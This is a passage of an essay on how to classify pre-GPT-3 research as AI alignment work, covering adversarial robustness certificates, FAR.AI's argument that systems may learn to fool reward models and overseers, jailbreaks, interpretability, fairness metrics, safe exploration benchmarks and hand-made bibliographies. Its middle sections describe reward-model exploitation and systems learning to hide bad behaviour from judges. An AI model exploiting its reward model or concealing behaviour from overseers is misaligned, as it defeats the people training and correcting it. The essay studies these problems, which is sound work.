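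Adversarial testing can be useful even where nobody expects an attack, because if someone trying hard to make a model fail can't do it, the model is unlikely to fail by accident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher known for breaking published defences, made this point to alignment researchers in about 2024, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

A reader of Christiano's argument on worst-case behaviour doubted that any of this could be done at scale and with guarantees. Adversarial training works only if the adversary finds every kind of failure, and it is hard to know when that has happened. Verification needs a specification, and much of the difficulty of AI safety is that nobody can write down exactly what people want. The certificates for image classifiers avoid this problem because their specification is trivial: the output must not change. "Never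 do anything catastrophic" has no such formula, so verification in Christiano's sense is a much harder research problem than the one Wong and Kolter partly solved.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a separate argument for counting robustness research. Most proposals for aligning a powerful system use a second model to help train or check it. The second model may be a reward model or, in debate and similar schemes, a model that assists the human judge. If the main system can find inputs that the second model evaluates incorrectly, the proposal fails.

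According to FAR.AI, the danger is greatest when the main system is trained on the helper's verdicts, because it is then rewarded for fooling the helper. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for reward modelling and for most schemes in which models help with oversight. It rates the risk as low to medium for training by imitation and for tools that inspect a finished system without training it. It calls these ratings subjective.

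The best evidence that capable systems remain exploitable comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Go programs are built to resist opponents, so the result counts strongly against the hope that systems automatically become robust as they improve. It is less direct evidence about reward models, which judge behaviour instead of playing against an opponent.

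A reviewer at the time could also have used the helper argument to include some robustness papers, because Leike and colleagues had already warned in 2018 about agents that exploit their reward models. It is less clear which papers the argument would include. An agent in training can produce an entirely new movement that happens to score well but is far from any example that people have judged. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 would ensure that two nearly identical images get the same verdict, but it wouldn't cover the new movement.

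One can still defend work on small perturbations as a first step. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness within an ε-ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. An overseer whose judgment changes when a few pixels change would soon fail against a system that benefits from changing them. But a trustworthy overseer needs many things, including reliable computer chips, and nobody counts chip testing as alignment research. To include the certificates on these grounds, one has to believe that solving robustness to small perturbations would have taught people how to achieve robustness in general.

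### What small perturbations leave out

The most basic objection to counting such work is that a guarantee about small changes has almost nothing to do with what a system is for. Suppose people comparing clips of a robot hand are fooled by the camera angle and approve of a hand that only seems to hold a ball. A reward model trained on their answers will also score that behavior highly, and a robustness certificate would only prove that the score stays high under small changes to the clip. Wong and Kolter acknowledge the limitation in their own setting, where an image can pass their test for tampering even though the network has misclassified it.

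They also acknowledge that small pixel changes are only one kind of attack. Other researchers had fooled face-recognition software with specially made glasses and image classifiers with simple rotations, and neither attack stays within an ℓ∞ limit. FAR.AI adds that defending against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another.

Another objection is that industry and governments would pay for this research anyway, and the funding of these papers is consistent with that. DARPA, the American military research agency, supported Wong and Kolter's work. Jeremy Cohen had a grant from the Bosch Center for AI, an industrial laboratory where Kolter also worked. Raghunathan and colleagues mention air traffic control and self-driving cars as places where certificates would be useful.

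This is a strong argument for guiding donors, and MIRI's preference for "uncrowded" topics rested on similar reasoning. But it is a poor rule for counting alignment research, because whether a paper counts would depend on who else might have written it. The rule would also exclude research on training with human feedback, including the simulated backflip, because companies had good commercial reasons to fund that research.

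A third complaint is that robustness researchers overstated what their work did for safety. One machine-learning researcher remembered rooms full of conference posters on small variations of ε-ball attacks and defences. Nearly all of them included claims of some benefit for safety or alignment, and the researcher thought nearly all of those claims were wrong. Adversarial training also removes the errors a research team can see, which improves the product but leaves the errors nobody can see. A model trained against one kind of attack often remains vulnerable to others. The same researcher still thought adversarial methods had some place among the tools of machine learning.

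This is one person's memory, with no list of papers or count to support it, and it doesn't fit the best-known certificates very well. Wong and Kolter justify theirs by the consequences of a classifier being fooled even once in a high-stakes setting, and Cohen and colleagues justify theirs by the fact that image classifiers are easy to fool. But the complaint raises a problem for anyone who classifies papers by their stated motives. If the memory is accurate, a search for papers that mention safety in the introduction would have found the weakest work in the area and missed some of the strongest.

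People who want robustness to count as AI safety research don't always want much of it. In a later forum discussion, one advocate argued that it belonged among the research directions that "count" as useful AI safety research, because the field would soon have to absorb thousands of newcomers, but thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of what safety-focused researchers produce. Counting every robustness paper at full weight would give the area a far larger share. Critch's scores for ten research areas, which include a related kind of robustness, are one attempt to separate whether an area belongs in the field from how much weight it should get.

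### More samples instead of more robustness

One objection to FAR.AI's argument about exploitable helpers concerns what happens when people keep giving feedback during training. If correct, it would weaken the whole case for counting robustness as alignment research.

If a system learns to exploit a flaw in its reward model, its outputs become strange, and some of them reach human judges during routine data collection. The judges rate them poorly, the reward model learns from those ratings, and the exploit no longer earns a high reward. If the system finds another flaw, the same process corrects it. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the kind of output the system currently produces, rather than every possible input, and only until the next batch of human judgements. On this view, the only effect of weak robustness is that training needs more samples, a need developers already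 want to reduce because human judgements cost money.

Ordinary practice supports the reply in two ways. Developers usually penalise a system for moving too far from its starting model, which limits how far it can exploit a flaw in the reward model. Training on human feedback also plainly works on current language models, even though anyone can fool the reward models with some effort.

A defender of FAR.AI's position partly accepted this picture but thought the number of extra samples might be enormous. If the reward model generalises well from each correction, that number grows slowly. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, it could grow exponentially, and the reward model would then save hardly any labour. Deliberate adversarial training is a more direct form of the same process, and models that go through it remain vulnerable. The defender also worried about systems that have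 to learn something no human can do, which would take far more training than drawing out an ability the model already has. Judges might not keep up, and if training rewards bad behaviour for a while before anyone notices, later corrections may teach the system to hide it instead of dropping it.

Both sides assumed that the human judges can't be fooled. The person who raised the objection stated this assumption openly and regarded human robustness as a separate problem.

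The disagreement is mostly about how many human judgements training would need with and without better robustness, which neither side had measured. If the number stays low, robustness research is one of many ways to make an alignment method more efficient, and has about the same claim to be alignment research as a faster training algorithm. If the number grows very rapidly as systems improve, the method needs a robust reward model to work at all.

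### Judging a 2018 paper by later events

By the mid-2020s, after a decade of this work, several researchers who had taken part were unhappy with it. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that later tests showed most newly proposed heuristic defences to be flawed, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. They blame a habit of chasing benchmark scores without rigorous evaluation. Certificates were valid by construction, but Schwinn and colleagues note that most certification methods either failed to scale to large datasets or, like randomized smoothing, required a great deal of computation.

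Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations as a toy problem and say that even this is largely unsolved. Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* provides further evidence, though it is not independent support for their verdict because he is one of the co-authors. He shows a defence from a leading security conference whose accuracy rose when its authors attacked it, a sign that the attack was pushing in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing a single character of the code, and accuracy under attack fell to about 5%. He also plots the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and finds that it had roughly levelled off since 2020. He puts the decade's output at more than nine thousand papers.

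The nine thousand papers include work from several years after GPT-3 as well as from the years before. Even so, counting a modest share of them as alignment research would add more papers than a small field produced in total.

Meanwhile, adversarial robustness had become much more obviously relevant to alignment. People learned to get forbidden answers out of language models with cleverly worded requests, or "jailbreaks", and the companies that had trained those models to refuse faced a problem that robustness researchers recognised at once. Schwinn and colleagues use the term "adversarial alignment" for an aligned model's ability to keep to its training objective when someone tampers with the input. This later connection does not by itself make the papers of 2018 alignment research.

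Adversarial robustness research on image classifiers has a looser technical connection to language model safety than the shared vocabulary suggests. Researchers limited attacks on classifiers to a small radius around each image, because a larger change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, can also change the right answer. A language model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the request, so there is no natural radius to limit the attacker. Rando and colleagues cite randomized smoothing as an example of what was possible when researchers could define the problem exactly, and they see little hope of defences on equally firm foundations for language models. The older research's experience of testing defences carried over best, including the lesson that there is little reason to trust a defence until a determined attacker has tried to break it. Carlini advised alignment researchers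 to choose problems that they can solve without first solving adversarial examples.

Even a closer connection would not settle how to classify a paper from 2018. If the test were whether work later proved useful for language models, much ordinary research on training neural networks would count as alignment research, since nobody could align a language model without it. The same test would exclude much of agent foundations. The defences' poor record is not a reason to exclude them either, because alignment research includes failed attempts. Someone measuring what the field worked on before GPT-3 needs a rule that a reviewer could have applied at the time, based on the paper and its stated purpose.

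Such a rule can still admit some papers in the area and exclude others. A 2018 paper on training an agent never to behave catastrophically, or on protecting a reward model from the agent that learns from it, addressed a problem that alignment researchers had already described as their own. The certificates developed by Wong and Kolter and by Cohen and colleagues were for image classifiers. They qualify only if the rule admits work because it might be useful, as Critch and Krueger's rule did in *ARCHES*. People later argued over whether to list these papers in a bibliography of AI safety research.

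## Arguments over interpretability, fairness and safe exploration

A rule based on a paper's stated purpose works less well for interpretability than for robustness. Chris Olah led some of the best-known attempts to find out how image classifiers work, and he thought a good deal about the safety of advanced AI but had written little about the connection. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), wrote up Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* because nobody had really recorded it before. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything people can.) The post appeared in November 2019, so a reviewer who read Olah's papers a year earlier would have had little evidence of his motive.

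Olah was probably not unusual in this. Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that most work relevant to existential safety also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and that authors are more likely to explain their work through those because the problems are concrete.

### Explaining an answer and reading a network

Some interpretability researchers wanted to explain individual predictions to the people who had to act on them. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of one input and records how the model's answer changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those answers, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. For a photograph, the weights show which patches pushed the model towards its answer.

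To test the method, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, and ten trusted the classifier. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did.

Olah and his colleagues wanted to know what a network computes in general, regardless of the input photograph. In 2017 they published a detailed study of feature visualisation. The method starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting picture suggests what the neuron detects, such as fur or the edge of a wheel. A 2018 article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined these pictures with estimates of how much each feature contributed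 to the network's output.

By March 2020 they were tracing the connections between neurons. In one well-known image classifier, they found a neuron that responds to cars and takes input from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. The connections from the window neuron are positive at the top of the picture and negative at the bottom, and those from the wheel neuron are the reverse. A person can read and check this small algorithm, which detects a car by looking for windows above and wheels below. The researchers called such a group of connected neurons a circuit.

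The same article showed how hard it would be to read a whole network in this way. In the next layer, the network spread its information about cars over several neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs, so anyone who labelled those neurons "dog" would have missed part of what they did.

### Whether both kinds belong

The best argument for counting interpretability as alignment research is that people may need to look inside a system to find out what it is trying to do. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah listed four ways in which interpretability could help and considered auditing the most important. He compared auditing to a mulligan, a golfer's free second try, because developers could examine what a system had learned before releasing it and catch a problem that ordinary testing had missed. He also suggested using a network as a "microscope", studying it to learn what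 it had discovered about the world instead of letting it act.

*Transparency and AGI safety* makes the stronger claim that work on transparency seems broadly useful, if not necessary, for solving inner alignment. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on, rather than another goal that produced the same behaviour during training. Two systems with different goals can behave identically in every test, so their behaviour may not be enough to tell them apart. This argument closely fits Christiano's definition, which is about what a system is trying to do.

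The image classifiers that Olah studied didn't pursue goals in the sense that worries alignment researchers. Finding a car detector shows that a network has a useful internal concept, but it doesn't show how to find a goal or that networks store goals in a recognisable form. The case for counting the circuits work as alignment research therefore rests on what it might lead to, as it does for certificates for image classifiers.

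Some alignment researchers also doubted that interpretability would lead far enough. One participant in a forum discussion kept asking optimists the same sceptical questions and felt that nobody had answered them well. Another agreed that interpretability was unlikely to provide a proof of safety, or to be enough if AI improved very suddenly. But if progress was gradual, this participant argued, developers could rely on ordinary engineering practice, and tools for looking inside a system were the most obvious thing to try. The same participant suspected that other supporters of the work, such as Olah and Hubinger, would justify it differently.

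The case for counting explanations of single predictions as alignment research is weaker. Such an explanation may help a doctor with an X-ray, but it covers one answer, not the system's aims. Some explanations also didn't describe the model reliably. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Several popular methods still highlighted much the same pixels, so their heat maps couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned.

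Critch calls a system "explainable" if someone can produce a useful account of its reasoning afterwards, and "transparent" if people can easily follow the important parts of its internal state. He reserves "interpretable" for systems whose reasoning is built so that inspecting it gives an accurate explanation without further engineering. He credits the idea of interpretable systems mainly to Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact.

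Critch would count all these kinds of research, because he judged research by its value for existential safety. His examples of valuable work include both Olah's 2018 article and a paper by Rudin and others on a readable model for predicting strokes. He expected interpretability to make developers less likely to misjudge their own systems and to make it easier to hold developers responsible. He thought its most important use might be in treaties, because competing countries find it hard to cooperate when they can't tell what each other's AI systems are doing. A paper can serve these purposes without being about a system's goals. He also predicted that companies would come to need interpretability to develop their products, and said he might lose enthusiasm if commercial or military aims took over the area.

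The two kinds of research are hard to separate in practice. The explanation of the husky classifier concerned single photographs, but it revealed that the whole model had learned the wrong rule, so it served as a small audit of the sort Olah had in mind. A reasonable test is whether a method helps people discover that a system has learned something its makers didn't intend. LIME and the circuits work both pass, while a heat map that only reassures a user doesn't. But the test would also admit a good deal of ordinary debugging, and someone who uses Christiano's narrower definition would still question whether a classifier's reliance on snow has anything to do with motives.

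### What fairness researchers measure

Fairness researchers had to define "fair" before they could train a model to be fair. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and A be the applicant's group, a or b.

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

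Equalised odds, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, takes repayment into account. The model must approve the same share of good borrowers in each group, and also the same share of bad ones:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

In this made-up example, each group has 100 applicants, and the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't.

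| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would not repay | 50 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved | 5 | 8 |
| Total approved | 45 | 24 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 89% | 67% |

The model satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity, because it approves 45% of group a and 24% of group b. The bank could raise approvals in group b to 45, but only 20 people there would repay, so at least 25 of the 45 would not. The model would then approve at least 31% of the people in group b who would not repay, but only 10% of those in group a, which violates equalised odds.

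Changing the numbers doesn't remove the conflict. If the model approves a share t of good borrowers and a share f of bad ones, and a share p of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is f + (t − f)p. When p differs between the groups, their approval rates can be equal only if t = f, which would make the model no better than chance at telling good borrowers from bad.

Another difficulty, shown in the last row of the table, is that an approval means an 89% chance of repayment in one group and 67% in the other, so a loan officer who treats all approvals alike will misjudge people. The argument over ProPublica's investigation of reoffending scores involved a similar conflict. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that made the software replied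 that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed soon afterwards that both complaints could be right. They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of reoffending in each group, the average score of people who go on to reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who don't. They proved that a scoring system can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups reoffend at the same rate. Better engineering can't remove the conflict for an imperfect system, so somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

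### Whose intentions count

This result supports one of Critch's main reasons for valuing the area. He describes fairness as human values that serve society as a whole and are hard to write into an algorithm, especially in a form nearly everyone will accept. While much alignment research concerned one person and one system, fairness researchers had to consider how a single system affects many people with conflicting interests. Anyone deploying a very powerful system would face that problem on a larger scale. Critch lists the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues as an example of valuable work for this reason.

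Critch's other main argument is that companies find it harder to call a regulation impossible once researchers have shown how to follow it. He calls the social and political pressure behind such rules "governance demand", and a company that meets it shows that its competitors could too. A regulator that has learned to enforce rules about discrimination might also be better prepared to enforce rules about more dangerous systems. Critch adds that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, so people who take fairness seriously may resist the reckless deployment of powerful AI.

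These arguments concern existential safety, which Critch distinguishes from alignment. He acknowledges that most fairness researchers did not do their work with existential safety in mind. Fairness research would have the same indirect benefits even if it had nothing to do with alignment, just as a country's experience of regulating medicines might help it regulate AI.

People who exclude fairness usually say that it concerns harms from present systems rather than an AI's goals. The bank's model might make profitable loans, exactly as the bank wants, and still treat the two groups differently, in which case it would be aligned but unfair. Amodei, Olah and colleagues strongly supported research on fairness in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), but described their own subject, accidents, as another class of problem. They listed fairness among "related problems", together with transparency,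 privacy and security, and expected useful overlap.

The weakness of this position is that discrimination is often a failure to do what the operator intended. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon wanted to find good engineers, but the tool had learned mostly from men's CVs. Alignment researchers describe the same kind of failure when a system learns from a poor measure of what people want. The tool was misaligned by the definition that Leike and colleagues used, which concerns whether a system behaves as its user intends. It is unclear whether the tool was misaligned by Christiano's definition, because it is hard to say what a program that ranks CVs is trying to do.

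People who approached AI from ethics also disagreed about where the subject belonged. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, accepted the alignment label in a 2020 article, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argued that researchers couldn't separate the technical problem from the choice of values, and that the central task was to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. That task is broader than working out how a bank's errors fall on two groups, but it still makes fairness part of alignment.

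Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argued in 2019 that fairness is a property of a whole social setting, such as a court or a workplace, and that computer scientists are wrong to treat it as a property of a model. They were writing about fairness research, not alignment. But if they were right, giving a model better aims could never be enough to make its use fair, and a definition of alignment that covers only the AI system would miss most of the problem.

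Whether fairness research counts as alignment therefore depends mostly on whose intentions a system is supposed to follow. If it should follow a single operator's, the recruiting tool counts but much fairness research doesn't, because that research aims to protect people from what operators want. If it should follow the intentions of everyone it affects, then Kleinberg and colleagues proved something important about alignment, even though their paper is about risk scores rather than advanced AI.

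### Safe exploration as a limit on cost

Unlike fairness, safe exploration had a published connection to alignment from early on. Amodei and colleagues gave it its own section and called it arguably the most studied of their five problems. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Many standard methods explore by choosing an action at random or by assuming that anything untried is probably good, and neither approach prevents that mistake.

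Engineers can often program a few prohibitions by hand, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for a system running a power grid.

Researchers often wrote the problem as a constrained one. The agent receives a reward r at each step for doing its task and a separate cost c for doing something unsafe. The aim is to find the policy, or way of choosing actions, that solves

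maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many episodes of training and d is a limit that a person chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2019 that the field adopt this as its standard form.

The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), the software released with the paper, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If a trip earns $10 and reckless driving allows three extra trips for every collision, the car earns more by driving recklessly whenever the fine is below $30. A designer who doesn't know this in advance may set the fine too low, or so high that the car makes no trips. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision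 rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Algorithms that adjust the fine this way are called Lagrangian methods.

Safety Gym has 18 simulated environments for testing such algorithms. In each, one of three robots has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding obstacles such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it does something unsafe. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit, d, at 25.

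They compared each algorithm with PPO, a standard method that ignored the costs. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO with an adjustable fine exceeded the cost limit by just 2.6% as much as plain PPO, but earned just 24% as much reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed for such problems, earned 78% as much reward but exceeded the limit by 59% as much. This contradicted an earlier paper whose first author, Joshua Achiam, also worked on the benchmark. The four-legged robot did worst. Plain PPO taught it to walk, but PPO with an adjustable fine earned almost no reward with it.

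So safe exploration was far from solved, even in a simulator with simple obstacles. The limit was also fairly weak. A robot that behaved perfectly in 39 episodes and did something unsafe on every step of the fortieth would have an average cost of 25 and would pass. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints, including a limit on the chance of a very high-cost episode, but didn't use them in the benchmark. They also point out that with standard methods of the kind they tested, a robot has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. It would have to hit people to learn not to hit them, which most people wouldn't call safe.

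### Why a list of accidents includes it and a test of intent may not

Amodei and colleagues counted harm done during exploration as an accident even when the designer had chosen the right objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, similarly includes the problem of building agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation.

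A test of intent may leave out accidents such as a robot putting a mop in an electrical outlet or knocking over a vase, because the robot may not know any better. Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and later wrote the narrow definition of alignment. He need not have changed his mind about whether such accidents mattered, because he was naming a smaller part of safety.

Safe exploration arguably counts as alignment research even under the narrow definition, because careful exploration also depends on what an agent wants. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Knowing which is safer takes very little knowledge, and an agent that cared about its owner's safety would use that knowledge. Rohin Shah had similarly argued that a well-motivated system would avoid irreversible actions while it was uncertain. If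 he was right, some reckless exploration is a sign of bad motives, but his argument also suggests that solving the motivation problem would make much separate work on exploration unnecessary.

Ray and colleagues knew that some safety researchers doubted the value of constraints. These researchers thought that a designer who can't write a correct reward function probably can't write a correct cost function either, so constrained learning only moves the alignment problem from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues replied that people could teach a system its cost function by the same methods they used to teach it rewards, such as comparing clips of its behaviour. They also thought that prohibitions might transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use to a robot making something else, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both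 tasks.

The reply makes a good case for combining constraints with alignment research, but it presents the benefits as conjectures, and the benchmark didn't test them. The benchmark's designers wrote the costs themselves, so the experiments measured how well an agent keeps to a correctly specified limit, whereas the critics were worried about how to specify one.

Other work in the area comes closer to the alignment problem. Amodei and colleagues describe one approach in which a person checks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The agent may take too many actions, or act too quickly, for a person to check them all, so it has to judge which ones are risky enough to ask about. This is a version of scalable oversight, which hardly anyone would exclude from alignment research.

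Robotics researchers had their own reasons to study safe exploration and kept studying it. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, draws on research about robots and autonomous vehicles. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) cites both *Concrete Problems* and Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision processes. The first citation suggests alignment research and the second suggests control engineering. A reviewer who looked only for the first could easily mistake an engineer's standard reference for evidence that alignment motivated the work.

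Interpretability, fairness and safe exploration each include some papers that almost any definition of alignment would admit and many more that few definitions would. Nearly every definition covers a tool for discovering an agent's hidden goal or a method that lets an agent ask its user before trying something dangerous, but few cover a heat map for a radiologist or a slightly better score on Safety Gym. Fairness has the fewest papers that clearly qualify, mainly those on systems that discriminate when their operators don't want them to. Most other fairness papers qualify only if a system is supposed to serve everyone it affects. A reviewer who accepts or rejects a whole area will therefore misclassify some of its papers, but sorting them individually requires reading each one.

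## Hand-made reviews and the 2020 bibliography

Between 2016 and 2020, a few people read alignment papers one at a time to review or catalogue them, deciding whether each one belonged. None of them was trying to measure how much of the field was machine learning. Some wanted to advise donors and others wanted to explain the year's ideas, so a paper could be missing from their lists for reasons unrelated to whether it was alignment research.

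### A guide for donors

A forum user called Larks, who has a background in investment, published a long review of AI safety research every year from 2016 to 2020. To help donors decide where to give, Larks compared what each organisation had produced with what it had spent, much as a securities analyst compares companies. Readers also used the reviews as reading lists. One reader called the 2019 edition one of the most comprehensive bibliographies of alignment research, along with the spreadsheet for Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*.

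Larks reviewed the field one organisation at a time because donors give to organisations. Larks put most work from elsewhere in a separate section, and warned in 2019 that this section in particular left out a lot. A university researcher with no tie to a safety organisation could therefore do work Larks would have admired and still not appear.

Larks also asked how replaceable each paper was, meaning whether AI researchers with no concern for safety would probably have written it anyway. MIRI's mathematics did very well by this measure in the first review. Larks thought MIRI might be making a mistake by moving into machine learning in 2016, since mainstream researchers could more easily do that work, but conceded that they mostly hadn't. Replaceability affected how much credit a paper earned, but not whether it counted as safety research. Four years later, the compilers of a bibliography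 required papers to pass nearly the same test to be included.

In the 2018 review, Larks briefly distinguished near from far safety research. Near research means making current machine-learning systems safer, on the theory that AGI will grow out of them and that researchers can't otherwise find out whether their ideas work. Larks's example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Far research means reasoning directly about problems that will arise with superintelligent AI and that ordinary research won't solve along the way. Larks suggested that people who favoured near research would be more likely to fund the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, and that people who favoured far research would be more likely to fund MIRI. Larks didn't know how to weigh one approach against the other. A year later, Larks added that near research gets faster feedback but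 that other people are more likely to do it anyway, while far research requires much more faith in theoretical arguments.

The passage is useful evidence of how the field looked in 2018 to someone who had read much of it. Larks treated machine-learning safety as one of two main approaches rather than a sideline to MIRI's theory. But the passage doesn't give each approach's share of the research, and those shares are hard to estimate from Larks's reviews because Larks gave some kinds of machine-learning work little space.

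In 2017, for example, Larks was pleased to see about 95 papers taking up the problems in *Concrete Problems*. The review discusses very few of them, so counting only those would miss most of the 95. Larks thought that making systems safer in some local way, without addressing the big problems, probably sped up the arrival of unsafe AI. Larks therefore didn't want to give such work much credit, and declined to name the papers in question.

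Larks was openly sceptical about some other topics. Larks argued that self-driving cars could cause only local tragedies, which their makers had every reason to prevent. On fairness, Larks wrote in 2018 that most discussion of biased algorithms came from writers annoyed that systems learned from data instead of from the writers' own moral views. In 2019 Larks still called the concern essentially political but accepted that it had some connection to the problem of learning human values. Larks's politics seem to have mattered here as much as any definition of safety, and a reviewer with different politics could have kept the same papers.

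The 2019 review gives each paper one of 19 informal tags. None is for a borderline area, so papers on those areas went under broader tags such as "ML_safety". That tag covers an experiment by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on whether agents trained in a few environments avoid disasters in new ones. It also covers a mathematical paper by Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded, about an idealised learner that avoids irreversible mistakes with a person's help. A count of machine-learning experiments based on this tag would therefore include a proof. In 2020 the list gained a "Transparency" tag, the first for anything close to a borderline area.

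Larks's choices within an organisation are harder to interpret. The 2019 section on OpenAI discusses a proposal for regulating AI, two pieces by Christiano, and an argument that AI safety needs social scientists. It omits Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe exploration that OpenAI had released that November. Larks may have considered the benchmark too close to ordinary engineering, or may have missed it, and begins the review by apologising to everyone whose work it overlooks.

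### Shah's review of 2018 and 2019

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, organised his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* by idea. He left author and organisation names out of the text so that readers could judge the arguments without relying on who had made them. He estimated that he had about 500 articles to choose from, and he linked to more than 300.

Near the beginning of the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah lists areas that he considered relevant to alignment but had "barely touched on": interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy, which is the attempt to show that self-directing machines will behave safely. His main reason was that he hadn't been following these areas and couldn't have summarised them well. If a count of the review's links finds few papers on adversarial examples, that reflects what Shah had read, not what he thought was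 relevant.

He did write briefly about two of the areas, adversarial examples and interpretability. He warned that he was no expert on adversarial examples and hadn't read the "huge mountains of work" from the previous year. He thought that robustness to tiny pixel changes was an interesting unsolved problem, but that no realistic attacker would limit themselves to such changes. He thought interpretability could help people find out what an agent knows and what it would do in other situations.

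Shah also preferred articles that offered conceptual insight. He left out most papers whose main contribution was a better score on some measure, or linked to them without much comment. He called such papers "obviously important", because alignment techniques eventually have to work well, but there was little to say about them except that the score had improved. This filter excludes far more experimental papers than theoretical ones. Shah applied it even in the undisputed core of the field. After a short list of new methods for learning human preferences, he noted that he hadn't cited many recent papers because the area was so large. A count of his links would therefore understate machine learning's share of the field even if everyone agreed on what counted as alignment.

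His unfamiliarity with an area could also reduce his coverage of theory. In summarizing decision theory, he wrote only that there was some work on it and that he hadn't followed it very much.

Shah doesn't include fairness in his summary of the year's topics or mention it among the relevant areas that he neglected. He probably thought of it as a separate subject, but he didn't say so.

Shah's newsletter had summarised most of the articles in the review, and readers could search a database of the summaries. But when Larks's 2020 review came out, Shah called it a stark demonstration of how much work his newsletter didn't cover. Both read the field carefully, so the difference in their coverage is reason to doubt that either list was complete.

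### A database with a written rule

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a full rule for deciding whether a paper belonged, which neither Larks nor Shah did. They wanted to help donors assess organisations by their research, and to build a bibliography that others could extend, perhaps into a continually updated review of the field. They also hoped researchers motivated by TAI safety would use it to find each other's work.

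The database began with about 930 items. Riedel and Deibel tried to be comprehensive only for research that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020 in a traditional format, such as a journal article, conference paper, preprint or book. About 360 items fit that description. The other 570 or so were older work, blog posts, and papers from outside those organisations. Riedel and Deibel mention the difficulty of classifying more than 1,500 papers, so they apparently left out over a third of what they looked at.

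The 2020 bibliography drew on a list of 17 organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI, CHAI and FHI. Its compilers collected the organisations' publication lists and emailed each organisation to ask what was missing, and almost all replied. They found other papers through existing reviews and bibliographies, including Larks's reviews, Shah's newsletter, *ARCHES* and MIRI's 2014 agenda.

The hand-made lists are therefore not independent. Riedel had commented on a draft of Larks's 2017 review, Larks gave feedback on the database, and Larks's 2020 review cites the database's figures on citations. If a paper appears in both the database and a Larks review, the second appearance may add little evidence that it belonged. But Riedel and Deibel rejected some of the papers they imported, and kept them in the library under the tag "NotSafety", where others can see them.

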